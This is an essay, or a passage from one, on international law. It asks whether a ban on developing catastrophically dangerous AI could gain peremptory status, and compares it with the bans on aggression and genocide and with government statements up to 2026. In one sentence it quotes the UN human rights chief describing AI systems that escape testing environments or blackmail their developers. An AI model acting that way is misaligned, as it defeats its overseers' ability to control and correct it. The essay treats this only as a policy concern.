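In the nineteenth century a government could lawfully go to war to collect a debt or take a province. In August 1928 fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris and renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". By 1939 the Pact bound 63 states, including Germany, Italy and Japan. It did not define war, create a court or set a penalty. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 without declaring war and called the invasion self-defence.

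The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state, whether or not anyone declares war.

The next year an international tribunal at Nuremberg convicted twelve German leaders of crimes against peace. Their lawyers argued that aggressive war had not been a crime when they started it. The judges replied that the Pact had made such wars illegal, and that people who plan an illegal war with such terrible consequences commit a crime. Neither the Pact nor the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare mentioned punishment, but courts had long punished soldiers for violating the Convention's rules. The Soviet Union, which supplied two of the judges, had invaded Poland in 1939. The UN General Assembly still affirmed the tribunal's principles unanimously in December 1946.

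In 1966 the International Law Commission called the UN Charter's ban on force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. Diplomats had been trying to define aggression since the 1920s, but the General Assembly did not adopt a definition until 1974, when it did so without a vote. The definition covers a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade and letting another state use one's territory to attack a third state. The list is open-ended, so the Security Council can treat other acts as aggression.

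The ICJ considered the ban on force in 1986, when it ruled against the United States for laying mines in Nicaragua's harbours and arming the Contra rebels. The Court quoted the 1966 statement and noted that Nicaragua had called the ban peremptory and that the American lawyers had quoted scholars who did the same. But it used all this to confirm that the ban was customary law, and did not rule on whether it was peremptory.

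The members of the International Criminal Court did not adopt a definition of aggression precise enough for criminal trials until they met in Kampala in 2010, 44 years after the International Law Commission's statement. They limited the crime to leaders who can direct a state's political or military action, and to "manifest" violations of the Charter.

Lawyers still dispute whether the peremptory ban covers all use of force or only aggression. In 1966 the Commission referred to the use of force, but in 2001 it said states generally agreed that the ban on aggression was peremptory, and its 2022 list also refers to aggression. The difference matters in small cases. A border patrol that fires a few shots into a neighbouring country uses force, but few people would call that aggression. Green found the broader ban, on force, hard to state in one sentence. An AI ban could follow the narrower model,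 with a broad prohibition in ordinary law and peremptory rank only for the gravest breaches. This is close to the wording that seemed most workable, a short peremptory core supported by a treaty.

### Genocide

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. In resolution 96(I) of December 1946, the General Assembly unanimously declared genocide a crime under international law. The resolution covered the destruction of "racial, religious, political and other groups" but did not specify which acts counted as genocide.

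Two years later the Assembly adopted the Genocide Convention by 56 votes to none. The Convention defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. To reach agreement, governments accepted a narrower rule than the one they had proclaimed in 1946, dropping political groups partly because of Soviet opposition.

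The ban on genocide became binding on all states quickly. In November 1950 the General Assembly asked the ICJ whether a state could join the Genocide Convention while rejecting parts of it. In its answer of May 1951, the Court observed that the Convention's principles bound states "even without any conventional obligation". The Convention was then two and a half years old, and the United States would not join until 1988.

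The ban on genocide was recognized as peremptory much later. In 1966 some members of the International Law Commission suggested it as an example of a peremptory norm, and in 2001 the Commission included it among the norms that were "clearly accepted and recognized" as peremptory.

The ICJ followed in 2006, in a case the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Rwanda. The Court could not hear the case because Rwanda had not accepted its jurisdiction, but it remarked in passing, without surveying what states had accepted, that the ban on genocide was "assuredly" peremptory.

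On 19 November 2026, the ICJ found a state guilty of genocide for the first time, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). The case concerned the Myanmar army's attacks in 2017 on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the Court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Nine judges found genocide and six dissented. The majority included Dire Tladi, who had drafted the 2022 conclusions, and Hilary Charlesworth, the critic of the traditional list of peremptory norms.

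The judges disagreed mainly about how to prove intent. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, explains in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the majority kept the old test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The dissenters thought the majority had applied it too flexibly. Cohen and Shany argue in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the majority's new approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. So lawyers were still arguing over the limits of genocide twenty years after the Court called the ban peremptory.

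### The two bans beside an AI ban

| | Aggression | Genocide | Proposed AI ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Using armed force against another state | Killing members of a group, or one of four other listed acts | Developing catastrophically dangerous AI, or allowing it on one's territory |
| Mental element | Deliberate use of force, whatever the motive | Intent to destroy the group | Not settled, but probably recklessness |
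| Actor | States, though courts can also try their leaders | States and individuals | States, though private companies do most of the work |
| Definition | 1974, and 2010 for criminal trials | 1948 | Several competing drafts |
| First treaty | 1928 | 1948 | None |
| Years from first treaty to recognized rank | 38, counting to the ILC's 1966 statement | 57, counting to the ICJ's 2006 judgment | Not applicable |
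| What violators say | They usually defend the act, often as self-defence | They deny that it was genocide | Developers defend the work openly |

### Harm done and risk created

A state commits aggression by attacking another state, but an AI ban would apply to a project that had not yet hurt anybody and might never do so.

The ban on threats of force may do little to narrow this gap, although a state can break it without firing a shot. In 2000, Surinamese patrol boats ordered an oil rig to leave disputed waters within twelve hours or face the consequences. The rig left, and in 2007 an arbitral tribunal held that Suriname had unlawfully threatened force. Suriname was trying to make someone give way, whereas a laboratory that trains a dangerous system may not be trying to coerce anyone, however much danger it creates. It is also doubtful that the ban on threats is peremptory, since the ILC's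 list includes the ban on aggression but not the ban on threats.

The Nicaragua judgment poses a more serious obstacle. The United States had complained about Nicaragua's military build-up, and the ICJ answered that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted the limit. The law therefore forbids a state to invade its neighbour but generally lets it build the army it would need to do so. The proposed AI ban would prohibit building the dangerous capability itself, which the ban on aggression has never done.

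#### The duty to prevent genocide

The duty to prevent genocide is a better precedent because it applies before the harm occurs. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia had not committed this genocide but had failed to prevent it.

The Court said that a state must act once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, and must use all means reasonably available to it. How much it has to do depends partly on its influence over the likely perpetrators. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the Bosnian Serb forces because it had supplied them with money and weapons. A state cannot excuse its inaction by showing that its own efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

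If this reasoning were applied to AI, the governments that host the leading laboratories would have the greatest obligations. The United States can inspect or close a laboratory in California, while Belgium can do little more than protest. The American government also could not defend doing nothing by arguing that a Chinese laboratory would have built the same system.

Under the 2007 judgment, a state could breach the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide followed. The Court seems to have changed this rule in November 2026. *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide* (Pavlopoulos, 2026) reports that the Court now accepts that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (Milanovic, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) also identifies the duty to prevent as the 2026 judgment's "one clear departure" from earlier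 case law. A government could therefore breach a similar duty for AI before any catastrophe. The Court didn't need this change to condemn Myanmar, where genocide had occurred, so it is unclear how later judges will apply it.

The Court can also order precautions before it decides whether anyone has broken the law. The Gambia's case against Myanmar took seven years to reach a final judgment. But ten weeks after The Gambia filed it in November 2019, the Court ordered Myanmar to "take all measures within its power" to prevent genocidal acts, according to *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM).

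Two difficulties remain. Earlier cases have shown the warning signs of genocide, such as hate propaganda, the arming of militias and smaller massacres. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, so a government could more plausibly say that it had no reason to expect one. The duty to prevent genocide also may not be peremptory, since the ILC's list and the 2006 judgment both mention the prohibition of genocide but not the duty to prevent it.

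The second difficulty is smaller than it looks. One example ILC members suggested in 1966 was a treaty "conniving at" genocide. If two governments promised each other to ignore a genocide on their territory, it is hard to believe any court would uphold the promise. The proposed ban similarly needs to prevent states from agreeing to tolerate dangerous AI development.

### Intent and recklessness

Genocide differs from other atrocities because it requires a special intent to destroy a protected group, Milanovic told the news agency Fena, according to Federalna's *Nova presuda ICJ-a otvara pitanje drukčijeg ishoda tužbe BiH protiv Srbije* (2026). If an AI system killed everyone by accident, its developers would not have committed genocide, despite the number of victims. A ban on AI development that required such intent would not cover nearly all the cases that worry AI researchers.

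The proposed ban would instead have to cover recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without justification. Some of the law close to existing peremptory norms already does this. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted a Bosnian Serb general, Stanislav Galić, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A government also breaks the ban on aggression if it invades its neighbour, even with good intentions.

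Recklessness would be easier to prove than genocidal intent in one respect. Six of the fifteen judges in the Myanmar case were not convinced of genocidal intent, because they thought forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain the killings. A court applying an AI ban would have to establish what a government knew about the risk, not its purpose, and safety tests and internal warnings might be good evidence of that knowledge. Using tests as evidence could give governments a reason not to run them, so the rule should also cover risks that governments ought to have known about.

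### Private laboratories

Only a state can commit aggression as the 1974 definition describes it, but private companies build most advanced AI. A company's conduct does not normally count as its government's. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ declined to hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, even though Washington had financed and armed them, because Washington had not controlled the particular operations in which they committed abuses. A government that merely buys services from an AI company, or subsidizes its data centres, would have a weaker connection to the company's conduct than the United States had to the Contras'.

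The law on genocide deals with private actors by making states responsible for their own failure to restrain them. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the ICJ held in 2026 that Myanmar had breached its duty to prevent genocide by doing nothing to restrain civilians who joined the army's attacks. The proposed ban likewise forbids states to allow dangerous AI development on their territory. Private ownership is therefore no great legal obstacle, though it makes violations harder for other states to detect.

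### A remembered atrocity and a forecast

Governments renounced war after a conflict that had killed around ten million soldiers, and condemned genocide after the Holocaust. The delegates who voted on the Genocide Convention in 1948 already knew that genocide was possible. An AI ban would have to rest on an argument about the future, which governments can reasonably disagree about.

Every norm on the ILC's list addressed a harm that had already occurred. States do sometimes ban things in advance, as they did in 1995 with laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, which no army was known to have used in war. But those weapons had limited military value, and hardly anyone describes the ban as peremptory.

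The most important difference between the proposed AI ban and the two older bans is probably that the older ones responded to suffering that had already happened. That suffering gave people in very different countries the same reason to accept each ban, and it supplied clear central cases. Diplomats could argue for decades about the definition of aggression because everyone knew it included Germany's invasion of Poland. An AI ban has no such case, though a smaller disaster that governments traced to AI might supply one. Relying on that would mean waiting for people to die, and the first disaster might not be small.

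### Open pursuit, denial and excuses

States that commit genocide almost never defend it. Myanmar says its forces were fighting terrorists, and its government called the 2026 judgment unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). States that attack their neighbours usually admit the attack but claim a legal right to carry it out.

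In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ said that a customary rule does not need perfect obedience. If a state appears to break a rule but defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within it, that defence confirms the rule, whether or not it is valid. The United States accepted that it needed a legal justification for using force when it argued that it was defending El Salvador against Nicaragua.

AI developers and the governments behind them openly try to build ever more capable systems, and they often promise to do so safely. These promises resemble excuses, but the ICJ's reasoning applies only if there is already a recognized rule that a state can appeal to. A government that promises safety may be reassuring voters or investors, without believing that international law requires anything of it. The promise would be much stronger evidence of a legal rule if the government said that building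 the system without safeguards would be unlawful.

Open pursuit of dangerous AI does not rule out a ban, since governments once waged war openly too. Before 1928 they declared wars, celebrated them and kept the territory they won. In 1931, three years after the Kellogg-Briand Pact, Japan justified its conquest of Manchuria as self-defence. Governments changed how they justified war long before anyone called the ban on aggression peremptory, and a similar change in how they justify AI development would be an early sign that an AI ban was becoming law.

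### Are the decades a guide?

If states signed a first treaty against dangerous AI in 2030, and recognition took as long as it did for aggression, the ban would become peremptory in 2068. If recognition took as long as it did for genocide, the date would be 2087, and either date could be too late to matter.

These figures overstate the delay because they depend on when courts or states had occasion to address a norm's status. The ICJ rules only on cases that reach it, and the Vienna Convention did not define peremptory norms until 1969. The ban on torture was recognized faster. States adopted the Convention against Torture in December 1984, and exactly fourteen years later the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia called the ban peremptory in a judgment that the International Law Commission cites. On that timetable, an AI ban adopted in 2030 would be recognized as peremptory in 2044.

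However, all three of these norms gained peremptory rank. The comparison leaves out candidates that never did, so it can show how long success has taken but not how likely a new candidate is to succeed.

#### Can custom form quickly?

In 1965 the lawyer Bin Cheng argued that customary law could be "instant" if states clearly agreed on it. His example was outer space. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and other governments did not object when it passed over their territory. By 1963 the General Assembly had declared, without dissent, that space was free for all states to explore and that none could own it.

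The ICJ accepted part of this idea in 1969, when it said that a custom could form in a short period, provided that practice was "extensive and virtually uniform" and included the states whose interests were specially affected. The ILC also requires no particular length of time, though it said in 2018 that "instant custom" does not exist. The 1951 opinion on genocide shows how little time a court may require when nearly all governments have condemned something.

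The example of space is encouraging for an AI ban in one way. Only two states could reach orbit at first, and once they agreed on the basic rules, no other state could defy them. Agreement between the United States and China might have a similar effect on AI. But the space rules mostly let the two leading powers continue what they were doing, whereas an AI ban would require them to stop.

Another problem is that the practice supporting a ban consists of abstaining. In 1927 the ICJ's predecessor held that states' failure to prosecute foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas would create a custom against such prosecutions only if states abstained because they felt a duty to. Most countries do not build frontier AI because they lack the money, chips and engineers. Their abstention is not evidence of a legal ban unless they also say that the law requires it.

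Even if the ban quickly became customary law, that would complete only the first of the ILC's two steps. States would still have to accept that they could not agree among themselves to set the ban aside. The ILC's method requires no waiting period between the steps, so states could take both at once, for example in a General Assembly resolution declaring that dangerous development is unlawful and that any treaty permitting it is void.

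### Have recent wars weakened the ban on aggression?

Giving an AI ban peremptory rank may seem pointless if powerful states can ignore the ban on aggression, the best-known peremptory norm. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, eight months before the wider war of 2026.

By the Nicaragua test, recent fighting has weakened the ban on aggression less than it might seem. Russia told the Security Council in 2022 that it was acting in self-defence. The United States described its 2025 strikes as collective self-defence on behalf of Israel. Many lawyers rejected both claims, but neither government argued that states are free to attack each other.

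The reaction of other states also counts. In 2014 a hundred states voted in the General Assembly to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity, and in March 2022, 141 voted to deplore Russia's aggression, with five against. Support had fallen by February 2025, when a resolution that again called for Russia to withdraw won 93 votes and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. Washington was trying to negotiate a peace, which gave governments diplomatic reasons for their votes, so the drop does not show that states had stopped regarding conquest as unlawful. But a norm that depends on acceptance could erode if states repeatedly decline to condemn breaches of it.

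## Whether states accept an AI ban today

The bans on aggression and genocide each began with governments jointly condemning the conduct. Governments do not seem to have jointly condemned the development of catastrophically dangerous AI, and many are helping to fund more powerful systems. As of December 2026, the proposed ban therefore meets neither of the ILC's criteria, because it is not a rule of general international law and states have not accepted that they may never set it aside.

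Governments have nevertheless said a great deal about AI since 2023, and a few of their statements come close to a limit on development.

### What governments have agreed to

The broadest agreement is in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions on AI do not bind states but can show what they accept. The Assembly adopted its first on 21 March 2024, according to *International Organisations and AI*, a guide by the Austrian regulator RTR. The United States proposed the text, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and it passed without a vote. It calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. This is probably the closest all UN members have come to a prohibition, but it covers only the use of AI, so it would not apply to a company that trained a dangerous system and kept it in the laboratory.

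In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping poorer countries develop AI, again without a vote. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The consensus broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. Governments that object to a scientific panel are unlikely to accept a permanent ban soon.

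The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, pointed out that every country has a seat there, which no group of powerful states or companies can offer. This would make it a good place to look for a representative majority. However, the Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss AI, not to negotiate law, and confined it to non-military AI. A ban with the same limit would not cover militaries, which are among the most likely developers of catastrophically dangerous AI.

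#### Warnings about catastrophe

Fewer states have endorsed warnings about severe danger. Twenty-eight countries from every inhabited continent, including China, backed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. They also affirmed "the need for the safe development of AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), which implies that development will continue.

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement in Seoul, but this time China did not sign. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says the signatories agreed that AI could pose severe risks by helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons.

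*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, is the text closest to the concerns behind the proposed ban. It had 22 signatories from 20 countries at launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). Eleven of the countries are European and none is Latin American. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

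The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They asked for compulsory testing before release, and for UN members to explore creating an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold is presumably not forbidden under this proposal, since states would meet after a developer had crossed it.

In Paris on 9 November 2026, six governments signed a further declaration alongside ten companies and several civil society groups. Of the six, only France had not signed the September call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names loss of control as a risk to reduce, but it opens by reaffirming a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and widely available.

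#### The one treaty

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only one of these texts designed to be legally binding. Most of its signatories are European, but they also include the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. It binds only states that ratify it and needed five ratifications to take effect.

The convention's members must consider whether to ban certain uses of AI as incompatible with human rights or democracy, but they don't have to conclude that any should be banned. The convention generally exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, and it exempts national defence altogether. It therefore leaves out most of what the proposed ban would forbid. A member can also leave on three months' notice.

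#### The United States and China

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks recorded that agreement.

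A lawyer could cite the public remarks as evidence of what each government thinks, but the remarks are vague and come from only two states. They would be more useful if either government explained what it believed the law required.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, is even weaker evidence because it is an agreement between President Trump and companies, not between states. Its commitments are voluntary. The White House later announced that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

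The Accord's title could also mislead anyone collecting evidence. On the day of the signing, an executive order directed federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An American promise to keep super intelligence under control might therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions.

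#### Autonomous weapons

States have come closest to outlawing a kind of AI in their talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly to continue these talks. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and 15 states abstained. When an Assembly committee voted on a similar text in November 2025, the United States voted against it too.

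The main talks take place under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials in New York called for treaty negotiations to begin at the convention's review conference in November, according to *Statement*, by the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that published Aguirre (2026).

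The conference was about autonomous weapons, so nothing it decided could have produced acceptance of the proposed ban. A treaty on those weapons would not apply to a superintelligence that never used one. Still, if states agreed not to develop certain autonomous weapons, they would be banning the development of a kind of AI, not just its use, and campaigners could cite that as a precedent.

| Text or meeting | States | Does it bind? | Does it ban development? | Does it forbid derogation? |
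|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on AI, 2024 and 2025 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | No | No | No |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining, with support from every region | No | No | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU, from every inhabited continent | No | No | No |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 and the EU, from every inhabited continent | No | No | No |
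| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Mostly European, with some from North America and Asia | Only states that ratify it | No, and it exempts most research | No |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Open to all | No | No | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The United States, with companies | No | No | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 at launch, 11 of them European | No | No | No |
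| US-China summit, November 2026 | 2 | No | No | No |
| Paris declaration, November 2026 | 6, from Europe, North America and the Gulf | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons talks, November 2026 | More than 120 members of the 1980 convention, from every region | Only if they led to a treaty | Not of AI in general | No |

### Has any government called for a ban?

No government seems to have called for an international ban on developing superintelligence, but individual legislators have. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills to that effect in the United States and the United Kingdom.

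The British bill, from Labour MP Alex Sobel, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

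In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI and imprisoning violators for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

A bill that has not passed shows only what its sponsors want. The British government's reply is stronger evidence than the 70 signatures because the government speaks for the state. If Parliament passed the bill anyway, the United Kingdom might become the first country with such a ban. The law would be good evidence that one state wanted to forbid superintelligence at home, but not that it thought international law forbade it elsewhere.

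People usually ask for a treaty because they think the law does not yet include the rule they want. A government that called for a treaty banning superintelligence would be taking a large political step, but its call might also be evidence that it considered superintelligence lawful until the treaty took effect.

Some statements weigh against acceptance of a ban. Aguirre reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two months later, Trump was talking about joint guardrails with China. The two statements may be compatible, since someone can dislike international institutions and still make a deal with a rival, but neither helps establish a rule that binds all states.

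### What governments do about AI

States' conduct counts at both steps, and most of it supports building more capable AI. The American government titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. China has officially aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres.

Several governments that want tighter control are also helping to build the technology. The United Arab Emirates signed the September call while a very large AI campus was under construction in Abu Dhabi with American partners. Norway, whose prime minister headed the list of signatories, agreed with the United Kingdom in November 2026 to cooperate on computing power and defence as well as AI security (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

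A government can think that AI needs strict testing and also want good computers for its hospitals and universities without being hypocritical. No government has said that it is building a system likely to destroy humanity. If the ban covered only knowingly building superintelligence without reliable means of control, most public spending on AI would not contradict it. The same spending is much stronger evidence that states don't accept a ban on every system that "could" be catastrophic, because many governments support companies whose executives warn of catastrophe.

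National laws also mostly regulate development. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited practices such as social scoring and reading employees' emotions at work. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) observes that none of the prohibitions limits what a system may be capable of.

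The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, likewise places safety duties on developers of the largest systems. A legislature that tells companies how to develop something safely normally assumes that they may develop it. These laws might eventually support a duty of precaution, but they are evidence against a general prohibition.

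### Counting with Buell v. Mitchell

In the American death penalty case *Robert A. Buell v. Betty Mitchell, Warden*, the judges found that abolition by 61 countries, about 32 percent, was not enough to make a ban on the death penalty a peremptory norm. They did not say what percentage would have been enough.

For AI, the equivalent figure would be the number of countries whose law completely forbids developing superintelligence. That number appears to be zero.

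A much more generous count would include every country that has signed a warning about severe AI risk. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. The Seoul statement adds only Mexico and New Zealand. The September call adds ten more, including Finland, Norway and South Africa, and the Paris declaration adds none. The total is 40 countries, or about 21 percent of the UN's 193 members.

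The EU signed at Bletchley and Seoul in its own right. If its signature counted for all 27 of its members, which is doubtful, the list would grow by 17 countries to 57. That is just under 30 percent, still below the share the court found too small in *Buell*.

Even 57 would be an overestimate, since these countries have only warned about AI, while the 61 countries in *Buell* had abolished the death penalty. The 40 also include the United States and China, which lead the world in building AI. The *Buell* figure may itself have overstated acceptance, since a country can abolish the death penalty because its voters find it cruel, without believing that international law requires abolition.

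Counting support by the General Assembly's resolutions on AI gives a very different result, because all 193 members let them pass. But states can agree that AI should be safe and trustworthy without agreeing on whether they may develop superintelligence, so this count does not measure support for a ban.

*Buell* is not a strong precedent on method. The court limited its holding to whether customary law prevented an American state from carrying out executions that complied with the US Constitution. Judge Daughtrey declined to join the part about international law, because Buell had not properly raised the issue in earlier proceedings and Daughtrey saw no need for an advisory opinion on it. The judgment is also evidence of only one country's position, and that country, the United States, uses the death penalty.

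By the end of 2024, Amnesty International counted 113 countries that had abolished the death penalty for all crimes, close to 60 percent of the world's countries. Yet few lawyers would say that abolition has become a peremptory norm. An AI ban could likewise have the support of half the world's governments and still be far from peremptory status.

### Calls from people who do not speak for states

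Support for a ban looks much stronger if we count the tens of thousands of signatures on the Statement on Superintelligence. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations backed it, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* (2025). Its backers included former presidents and ministers from Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece.

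Under the ILC's conclusion 7(3), these signatures count only as context, because a former president has no more authority to bind a country than any other citizen. The call also covers much besides dangerous development, including the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons or conduct mass surveillance, so even a serving president's signature would have been ambiguous evidence.

In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further than most officials when he told the Human Rights Council that AI might be an existential risk to humanity. He said that a system which escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers is "too powerful", and asked the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines. His statement is unusually relevant to the proposed ban because it addressed what AI systems can do as well as how they are used.

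But Türk speaks for a UN office, not a state. The same is true of the outgoing UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who called that month for "responsible pacing" of AI. The Next Web points out that the Human Rights Council itself cannot bind states. However, if the Council's 47 member governments adopted Türk's words in a resolution, each vote would be evidence of that government's view.

The heads of AI companies have also asked for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both briefed the Security Council. Amodei told it that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He has called for slower development of frontier AI, and Altman has backed that call. But Amodei rejects a general pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so even this testimony does not support a ban.

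Companies have no formal say in whether states accept a ban, and one reason to welcome this is that they favor rules that suit them. But they know more than most foreign ministries about what their systems can do, and their warnings could later help show what a government knew about the danger. A government would struggle to claim it had not been warned if its leading developers had testified before the Security Council.

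United Nations meeting records show that one delegate asked for further careful consideration of the phrase "other actors" in conclusion 7(3). Giving civil society a larger role would make the ban appear to have more supporters, but it would also include companies and investors who oppose a ban, and it would not change what governments have done.

### A majority without the United States and China

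Suppose that 160 states, or 83 percent of the UN's members, accepted the ban as peremptory and the United States and China refused. Those 160 states would probably count as a very large majority, but it is less clear that they would be a representative one.

The 160 states could still come from every region and legal tradition. They could include Canada and Mexico from North America, Japan and Indonesia from East Asia, and many countries with legal systems similar to those of the two that refused. On a plain reading, the majority could therefore be representative without those two.

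A less formal reading leaves more doubt. According to a United Nations press summary of the debate on the 2022 conclusions, one delegate welcomed the word "representative" and insisted that acceptance must not depend on numbers alone. An American lawyer might use this to argue that a majority cannot represent the community on AI if it includes no country able to build the most advanced systems.

But countries without an AI industry also have a stake, and the history of apartheid counts against the American argument. South Africa was the state that practised apartheid as official policy, yet its opposition did not stop the prohibition from becoming peremptory. However, South Africa was isolated, whereas the United States and China have allies, customers and Security Council vetoes. If both refused to accept a ban, they would probably lead other states to refuse as well.

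#### Could their practice stop a custom from forming?

The greater obstacle is step one, where the practice of specially affected states carries particular weight. States that host the leading AI developers clearly qualify. In its 2018 work on custom, the ILC said that rules on navigation require looking at the practice of coastal states as well as the states whose ships sail past. It also warned against equating "specially affected" with powerful. By that reasoning, countries exposed to an AI catastrophe also qualify.

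That would stop two governments from deciding the question by themselves, but their practice would still count heavily. Countries that could not build superintelligence anyway would do little to offset it by abstaining. The choices of countries that supply the industry would matter more. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory that AI systems need. If they refused to sell to a project because they believed it was unlawful, they would be giving up revenue to follow the rule.

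The right of self-determination is an encouraging precedent. In 1960 the General Assembly adopted its declaration on ending colonial rule by 89 votes to none. Nine states abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States. The right is now on the ILC's list of peremptory norms, even though the states with the most colonies to lose did not vote for the declaration.

In its 2019 advisory opinion on the Chagos Islands, the International Court of Justice treated the declaration adopted in that vote as a defining moment in the formation of the customary rule. It also observed that none of the states taking part had contested the existence of the right, which was probably crucial. Colonial powers could dislike the declaration, abstain and delay, but they found it hard to argue openly that peoples had no such right. If the United States and China similarly abstained on an AI ban,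 it might still become custom. That would be much harder if they flatly denied that any such rule existed and continued development.

Chesterman and Hall think governments can at least begin without the United States and China. They propose an international AI agency started by a coalition of willing states, and say the two powers should not be able to "hold the entire process hostage at the outset". Their list of possible founders includes Britain, France, India and Japan. As of 22 September 2026, none of those four had signed the call for control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The proposed agency would give governments a shared place to study the danger, which might help them agree on a prohibition later, but it is not meant to license every model or ban any.

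### What the first real evidence would look like

The easiest way to start would be for a government to say, in a public statement or a UN debate, that international law already forbids developing superintelligence without reliable means of control. That would be evidence for step one. It would be better still to add that no agreement between states could permit it, which would be evidence for step two. A statement that AI "must" remain under control, like the one in the September call, leaves unclear whether control is a legal duty or merely sensible.

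A small country would risk little by making such a statement, so one alone would prove little. It might be most useful for getting other states to respond. The ILC accepts that silence can sometimes count toward a custom if states had the chance to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. Most governments would probably ignore a speech by one delegate, but they could hardly ignore a General Assembly resolution that put both sentences to a vote. Their explanations of that vote would be better evidence than all the AI resolutions so far, because they would directly address whether states accept a ban.

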